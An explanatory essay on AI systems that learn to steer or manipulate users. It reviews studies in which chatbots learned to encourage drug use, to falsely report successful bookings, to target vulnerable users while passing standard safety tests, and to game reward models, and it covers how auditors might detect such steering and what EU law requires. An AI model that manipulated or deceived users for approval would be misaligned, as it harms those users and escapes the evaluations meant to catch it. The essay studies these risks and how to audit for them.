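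In a live test, the small reward increased hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%, which is only about one more heart per 3,600 replies. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small reward and 16% with the larger one.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often send a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the larger reward, and the chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn to users who weren't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

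A system that was cultivating its users for later rewards would be unlikely to keep trying to end the conversation, so the behaviour makes sense only if the system is optimizing for an immediate reaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are associated with users staying active. If the share of a new user's replies that got hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The researchers would like to train on retention itself, which would reward lasting changes in users, but they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict.

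### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had a chatbot talk to users whose approval it could win by harmful means. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards, which had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, then ran another round.

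| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
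| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers because the chatbot had no sophisticated way of exploring and could learn only from random variation in its own replies. The amplification example above suggests why that can be enough. Gemma 2 models, a different family, also became much more harmful at sizes of up to 27 billion parameters.

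Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding this. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. The background information on the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the researchers removed these hints. Users tell a chatbot about themselves, whereas it usually knows nothing about the paid raters who score its answers, so from them it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

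Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the total. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot then switched from claiming false success to discouraging people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

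Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer.

These results are good evidence that a generator can quickly learn to manipulate people for immediate approval if people reward it. They are weaker evidence about user tampering, because the therapy and politics users already had the desires and opinions that the chatbot flattered. Only in the advice setting could the chatbot gain approval by changing the user. A simulated user who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, which the researchers call unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one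 or two. Longer strategies were harder to learn, as the credit assignment problem would suggest.

### Competition for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for harm in more ordinary tasks. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. One training method fine-tuned the models on the winning texts, and the other also taught them to predict the audience's reasons for choosing those texts.

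The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against the originals. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm tested, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. An audience that can't check such a detail has no reason to penalise it, just as the booking users couldn't see that the tool had failed.

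The percentages in the study's summary are much more alarming than the counts behind them. One model's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57%, but only from 0.9% of pitches to 1.4%, or from about 9 to 15 of the 1,024 test products. Its sales hardly improved, so competitive success can't explain the increase. The largest change was in the same model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts also became more popular, so training for an audience doesn't always make a generator less honest.

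El and Zou checked one of their results with people, who preferred the trained model's sales text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience had preferred it in 55.9%. At least for short product descriptions, a generator can learn from simulated people to write text that real people prefer. The people and the simulated audience both chose between finished texts, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

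### Pleasing the response model instead of people

Response models are less reliable for items unlike their training data, so a generator searching for the highest predicted score will find some outputs that people would love and others that the response model scores too highly. The further the generator moves from familiar material, the larger the share of overrated outputs.

Suppose the true appeal of songs has a standard deviation of 1, and the response model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar songs and 3 for out-of-distribution ones. If appeal and error are independent and follow bell curves, a song's expected appeal is its predicted score times 1/(1 + e²), where e is the standard deviation of the errors. A familiar song with a predicted score of 2 then has an expected appeal of 1.6, while an out-of-distribution song with a predicted score of 6 has an expected appeal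 of 0.6. A generator trained on the predictions will choose the second song and do worse. Gradients can make this worse, because following them moves the generator towards songs the response model overrates.

Systems in use show signs of this. After a certain point in training, AdLlama's text became repetitive or irrelevant while its predicted scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training early, guided by a second response model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings. Han and colleagues' response model had ranked ten earlier versions of the chatbot almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts. But none of those versions had been trained on its predictions, so the test couldn't reveal that the response model overrated goodbyes.

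Using a language model as the judge brings further errors. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They also asked language models to write answers at four levels of popularity. When asked for more popular answers, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with more votes tended to have more emotion and memorable expression, and slightly less explicit reasoning.

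The researchers then trained a simple predictor of popularity on the AI-written answers. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with popularity on other AI-written answers, which is almost perfect, but −0.07 on real answers. A predictor trained on real answers did much better on the AI-written ones, with a correlation of 0.76. Four language models that judged the real answers directly also did poorly, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.18. A generator trained to score well with such a judge would learn to explain everything at length, which would probably earn it few extra votes.

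Still, when 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with real ones, they preferred the AI's in 60% of pairs, and in 67% after the researchers had cut back the over-explanation. The annotators only had to pick one of two answers, while votes on a website also depend on who posted an answer and when. A generator can therefore please people in one situation and fail to in another. Zhang and colleagues also measured associations with votes, not what causes people to vote.

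The same weakness affects the evidence on manipulation. Williams and colleagues simulated all their users with language models, so their experiment shows what a generator learns when users respond in a certain way, but not how many real people respond that way. Errors in a response model also offer some protection, because a generator that has learned to exploit those errors may have little influence on real people. That protection weakens if a company keeps retraining the response model on real people's reactions to the generator's newest outputs.

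### Simulated users as a training signal

A response model that imitates individual users could, in principle, let a system practise long strategies that would be too slow or risky to try on real people. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records from a short-video platform. Given a user's last 150 interactions and a new video, it predicts whether the user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on it. It was right about 70% of the time, up from 67% before this training.

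The researchers then used the simulator, without further changes, to reward a smaller model for choosing books, films and local businesses. They could test several items on exactly the same simulated person, which is impossible with a real user, who changes a little after each one. The simulator's predicted film ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual ratings. The trained model picked the film a person had preferred 42.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% for OpenAI's much larger o3 model from 2025.

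That trained model is a recommender, so recommenders can benefit from simulated users too. Simulated users may even suit recommenders better, because the simulator learned from people's reactions to existing items and is more likely to be wrong about new ones.

Li and colleagues also let the recommender interact with the simulator for ten turns, adding each predicted reaction to the user's history before the next choice. The recommender earned more reward than the other systems they tried, but the reward came from the same simulator used to train it. They warn that errors may build up over several turns, and they did not test the recommender with live users.

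A simulator also has to distinguish a change in taste from new information about taste. When the researchers changed a user's past five-star ratings to one star, the simulator predicted less interest in similar items, as it should. But if someone's history contains a long run of study beats, the simulator could predict more interest in them for either of two reasons: people grow to like study beats by playing them, or people who play them usually liked them already. If the simulator confuses the two, a system trained on it could learn to spend ten days trying to change a taste that would not change in a real listener. To correct that error, engineers would need data from an experiment on real listeners, like the one with folk listeners proposed earlier.

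## Whether steering by a generator is harder to detect

A user might notice that a system is changing their tastes, an auditor might find a pattern across its outputs, or a researcher might show that it shifted people's preferences. Each of these methods can succeed where the others fail. A listener may rightly suspect that a music service is pushing study beats but have no proof that it changed anyone's taste, while an experiment may prove that it did even if no listener noticed.

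### What a user can notice

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. If the person knows about the influence and genuinely agrees to it, the researchers call it persuasion.

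Covertness is hard to measure because people who are asked whether a system influenced them may be wrong about how it works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Still, generated steering isn't always harder for users to notice. In the book experiment described earlier, people spotted persuasive talk more often than a change in the order of the books.

But that chatbot praised some books and warned people off others, which a careful reader can spot. A generator can also steer by choosing what to ask, which leaves much less to notice.

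### A question that leaves something out

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant:

1. Each task has two products with scores from 0 to 10 on three attributes. One product is strong on the first attribute, the other is strong on the second, and they are equal on the third.
2. A simulated customer has private weights for how much each attribute matters.
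3. A language model asks the customer which of two attributes matters more, and the customer answers honestly.
4. A separate model sees the products, the question and the answer, and recommends a product. It doesn't know which product has a sponsor.

Li changed only the instructions for asking the question. In the neutral version, Li told the model to ask about a useful trade-off. In a mildly commercial version, Li added that the platform would benefit from one product, but told the model to stay helpful. In a targeted version, Li told the model to compare the sponsored product's best attribute with the attribute on which the products were equal, and to leave out the rival's best attribute.

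Across 40 cases, the assistant recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions, 40% after mildly commercial ones and 70% after targeted ones. Judged by how the customers themselves weighted the attributes, the targeted questions led to worse results for 12 customers and better results for none. The mild incentive did not change the recommendations, and the model still asked about both of the attributes that mattered in 39 of 40 cases. The harm therefore came from an explicit instruction to ask one-sided questions, and the test provides no evidence that a model would do this without being told to.

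One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs 103 and scores 9 on one attribute, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B costs 114 and scores 4, 10 and 6 on the same attributes. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two very different customers both say comfort, and a simple statistical recommender gives both pair B.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
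|---|---|---|
| Weight on the attribute left out | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Weight on comfort | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weight on battery life | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value of pair A to the customer | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Value of pair B to the customer | 0.525 | 0.801 |

Pair B is right for the second customer and wrong for the first, but the two conversations are identical. Neither contains a false statement, and the recommendation follows from the answer. An auditor with only the transcript can't tell whether the assistant served the customer well. Li could tell because the experiment fixed the weights in advance.

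An auditor can still find the one-sided question by looking for it. Li had a language model judge 20 of the targeted conversations. All 20 passed a check on whether the recommendation fitted what the customer had said, including five in which the customer lost more than 0.05 in value. They all failed a check on whether the conversation had covered the main trade-off.

Li also calculated the most a customer could lose, given their answer. Someone who prefers comfort to battery life might care only about the attribute left out, and would then lose about 0.53 by taking pair B. If the assistant had compared that attribute with comfort, the most a customer could lose from the better choice would be less than 0.03, whatever the answer. With a limit of 0.05 on this loss, 34 of 40 neutral conversations passed, compared with 16 of 40 targeted ones.

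This check requires a formula for what each product is worth to people with different weights, though not the customer's real weights. Real shops have no such formula, and one for songs would be even harder to write. Li's customers and products were also invented, and all the product categories followed the same pattern, so the 30-point increase is not an estimate of what would happen with real shoppers.

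A recommender can do something similar by leaving the rival product off its list. An auditor with the catalogue can see that the product is missing, but there is no catalogue of questions the assistant could have asked. Li suggests that hidden products may be easier to verify.

### Finding a pattern when every song is different

An auditor can check a recommender by counting how often it plays each item. Suppose 1,000 folk listeners share their listening histories, and the same study-beats track appears in 300 of them. The auditor can listen to the track and ask why the service promotes it. A service that composes songs may never play the same one twice, so the auditor has to choose features to compare, such as tempo or the loudness of the drums.

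Suppose the service plays a listener 15 new songs a day for 30 days. Drum loudness varies randomly from song to song, and the service raises the average by 0.02 standard deviations a day. An auditor who knows to measure the drums will find an upward trend about 3.7 times as large as chance would typically produce, which is strong evidence.

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for might check 1,000 features. If the features are independent, about one in five unsteered listeners will show a trend at least that strong in one or more features, so the result for a single listener is much less convincing.

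If the service steers ten listeners in the same way, their combined trend is nearly 12 times what chance would typically produce, and the auditor will find it easily even among 1,000 features. If it steers each listener in a different direction, the trends don't add up, and the steering can be hard to prove for any one person. But the auditor can still detect it in the records of thousands of listeners by counting how many show a strong trend in at least one feature. That would be about 60% of steered listeners, compared with 20% of the others.

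These trends don't show whether the service changed the listener's taste or adapted to it. The listener may have started to like louder drums because of a friend. Recommender logs have the same ambiguity.

The records may not exist either. Carroll and colleagues (2023) cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies using highly personalised marketing may create too many user experiences to monitor or recover later. Willis also points out that courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, which makes little sense when a company aimed it at one individual at a particular moment. A company could solve the first problem by keeping each song, or the model version, prompt and random settings needed to make it again.

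Many services will combine ranking with generation, which creates further gaps. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), who work at Pinterest, argue in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* that researchers have paid too little attention to generative steps inside recommenders that don't hold conversations. They note that harm can come from the way the parts fit together, even if nobody intends it. An auditor who tests the ranker and the generator separately could miss such harm.

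### Testing a generator on fictional users

Generation also gives auditors some advantages. They can describe two fictional users who differ in only one respect to a generator and compare what it produces for each. Li's test similarly presented each customer with the same two products twice, switching which one was sponsored.

Fictional users cost little, so auditors can use many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%, an auditor needs about 42 independent conversations with each version of the assistant. Detecting a rise from 40% to 41% would take about 38,000 with each. Few studies could recruit that many people, but a program could run the conversations with fictional users.

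Auditors can create fictional accounts on a recommender too, but its recommendations depend on the current catalogue and on what other users do, so the same test may give a different result next week. The owner of a generator can keep a copy of the model and rerun the test under the same conditions. Outsiders have less control. Li, for example, had no supported way to fix the randomness in the commercial models.

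The fictional users have to include the people whom the system treats differently. The chatbot that learned to manipulate only 2% of its users behaved well with everyone else, and standard safety tests missed the problem. An auditor who drew 100 of its users at random would have a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. Even with two of them in the sample, the average result would hardly change.

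Fictional users also have no tastes to change. They can show that a generator is trying to steer people, but not that it succeeds.

An auditor inside the company can read the generator's instructions. Li's targeted instruction would immediately reveal the steering, whereas a ranker's learned numbers are much harder to interpret. But manipulation that a system learned in training may not appear in any instruction. For example, a reward for monthly listening minutes looks the same whether or not the system has learned to increase them by changing listeners' tastes.

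Carroll and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that the reward alone isn't enough to judge a system's incentives, because a language model can also learn manipulation by imitating its training data. At the time, there was no widely accepted way to demonstrate manipulation, even with full access to a model.

One test discussed in the literature is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A music company could retrain its service on simulated listeners whose tastes never change. If the new version no longer played study beats to folk listeners, the original had probably been playing them because they changed people's tastes. This puts Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering into practice, although the result depends on how realistic the simulated listeners are. The test works for both recommenders and generators.

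It is also clearer who is responsible for generated content. When a ranking rewards sensational posts, the platform can truthfully say that it never asked anyone to write them, and an auditor has to work out how many the creators would have written anyway. A company that generates the posts itself controls the model, the instructions and the reward, so most of the evidence is in one place. But the company also controls who sees that evidence, and it has little reason to publish anything that shows manipulation.

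### Predicting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before they release it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed each user, and what the user chose from each list.
2. Train a model to estimate the user's next preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a formula that converts them into the probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the model until the users' actual choices become likely under that formula.
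3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the model predicts a choice, and the simulation adds both to the user's history before the next list.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the resulting preferences with a baseline that the researchers consider safe.

In their formula, an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to its share of the list times e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the user and β measures how consistently the user picks high-value items.

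The two baselines are the user's original preferences and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. The distance from a baseline is the difference between how much the user values the items they choose under the new system and how much they would value those same items with the baseline preferences. For example, if a listener's songs are worth 8 by the tastes they have developed but would be worth 3 by the baseline tastes, the distance is 5.

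Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They trained the model on 7,500 ten-step histories, and it estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation based on exactly how preferences changed. They also trained a recommender to stay close to both baselines. Its engagement was 5.28, lower than the ordinary long-run recommender's, but the items users chose scored much higher by their original preferences, at 6.21.

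The predictions were less accurate for the recommender that changed users most:

| Ordinary long-run recommender | True figure | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Value of the same items by original preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Distance from original preferences | 7.57 | 4.30 |

The model predicted only 57% of the true distance. It still correctly ranked this recommender as worse than the one trained to stay near the baselines, so the method may be better at comparing systems than at measuring how much each one changes people.

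The model did much better when the researchers trained the recommender on the model's own simulations, predicting a distance of 7.29 when the true figure was 7.64. That recommender may have learned mostly strategies that the model could already represent. A system that learns from live users could find strategies that the model can't represent.

In step 3, the model must predict how users would respond after histories that don't appear in the data. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would make this easier. Their new recommenders chose from only six kinds of list, which limited how unfamiliar the histories could become.

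A generator adds items that are themselves unfamiliar. In the song model with 100 features, the generator's best song scores far higher than anything in the catalogue. Nobody in the past data has heard such a song, so predicting its effect requires extrapolation. A straight line and a curve that levels off might fit the old songs equally well but give very different predictions for the new one. Past data therefore can't settle whether generation is the stronger way to steer preferences or audiences limit its effect, because that also depends on whether the effect levels off.

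A generated song may also change a listener's preferences through a feature that the model doesn't measure. If the model represents songs by tempo, instruments and mood, its predictions won't account for the effect of a singer using the listener's name. A company could reduce these errors by first playing new songs to a small group of volunteers and measuring what they choose later, but it would have to repeat this as the generator produced new kinds of song.

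### Showing that the system changed people

The most convincing evidence that a system shifts preferences comes from a randomised experiment like the ones proposed earlier. Generated songs cause few problems for such an experiment because it compares whole systems, so listeners in the same group can all hear different songs. Finding out which songs caused a shift is harder, but researchers could investigate by playing stored songs to new listeners.

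Access is a bigger obstacle. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that most recommenders are proprietary and that companies rarely allow research that could embarrass them. Twitter had published parts of its algorithm, but not the model weights, which an auditor would need most. Researchers can sometimes work without the company's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they used a browser extension to rerank X's feed. A similar extension could replace some of a chatbot's replies with neutral ones.

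Even a clear shift in preferences may not be manipulation. To judge whether the shift was harmful, researchers need to know what would have happened without the recommender, and that depends on what they assume would replace it. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper lists several possibilities, including random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's system and no platform at all. People might become more polarised under any of these, so treating one as natural is a value judgement.

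One proposal is to ask users what they want for themselves, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. For the folk listener, this could distinguish a welcome discovery from an unwanted one. The later answer is less reliable, though, because a listener who has come to love study beats will probably approve of the change.

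### What European law offers

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban in *Article 5* covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

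The ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This matters for systems that learn manipulation in training. An instruction like Li's would be evidence of an objective, but for learned manipulation a regulator would probably have to show an effect, which is much harder. Because the ban also requires significant harm, it probably doesn't cover a gradual move from folk to study beats, but it might cover a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person to take drugs.

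Since 2 August 2026, users have had new rights to information under EU rules that should help people recognise when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Generators already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking their output so that others can detect it (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin' to Me?*).

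These rules reveal that a song is AI-generated, but not why the service chose to make it or what reward the generator was trained on. The information may not make people more cautious either. In an experiment described earlier, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less.

The Digital Services Act does more for auditors by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The companies publish their assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe these reports as lengthy and often hard to understand in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They built a searchable library of the reports that anyone can query with an AI assistant.

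On 31 August 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The risks OpenAI must assess include effects on elections, fundamental rights, children and mental well-being. A change in political views could fall within that list, but a harmless change in musical taste probably wouldn't.

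It is unclear how much of the service is covered by ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk, notes that the Act has no separate category for large AI services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

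From January, vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data to study these risks and whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Such data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

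Access also depends on what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data", and argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering mainly aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A table of how often a recommender played each song to each type of listener could still reveal a pattern, but if a service composes every song for one person, the same table would be almost useless without the songs themselves.
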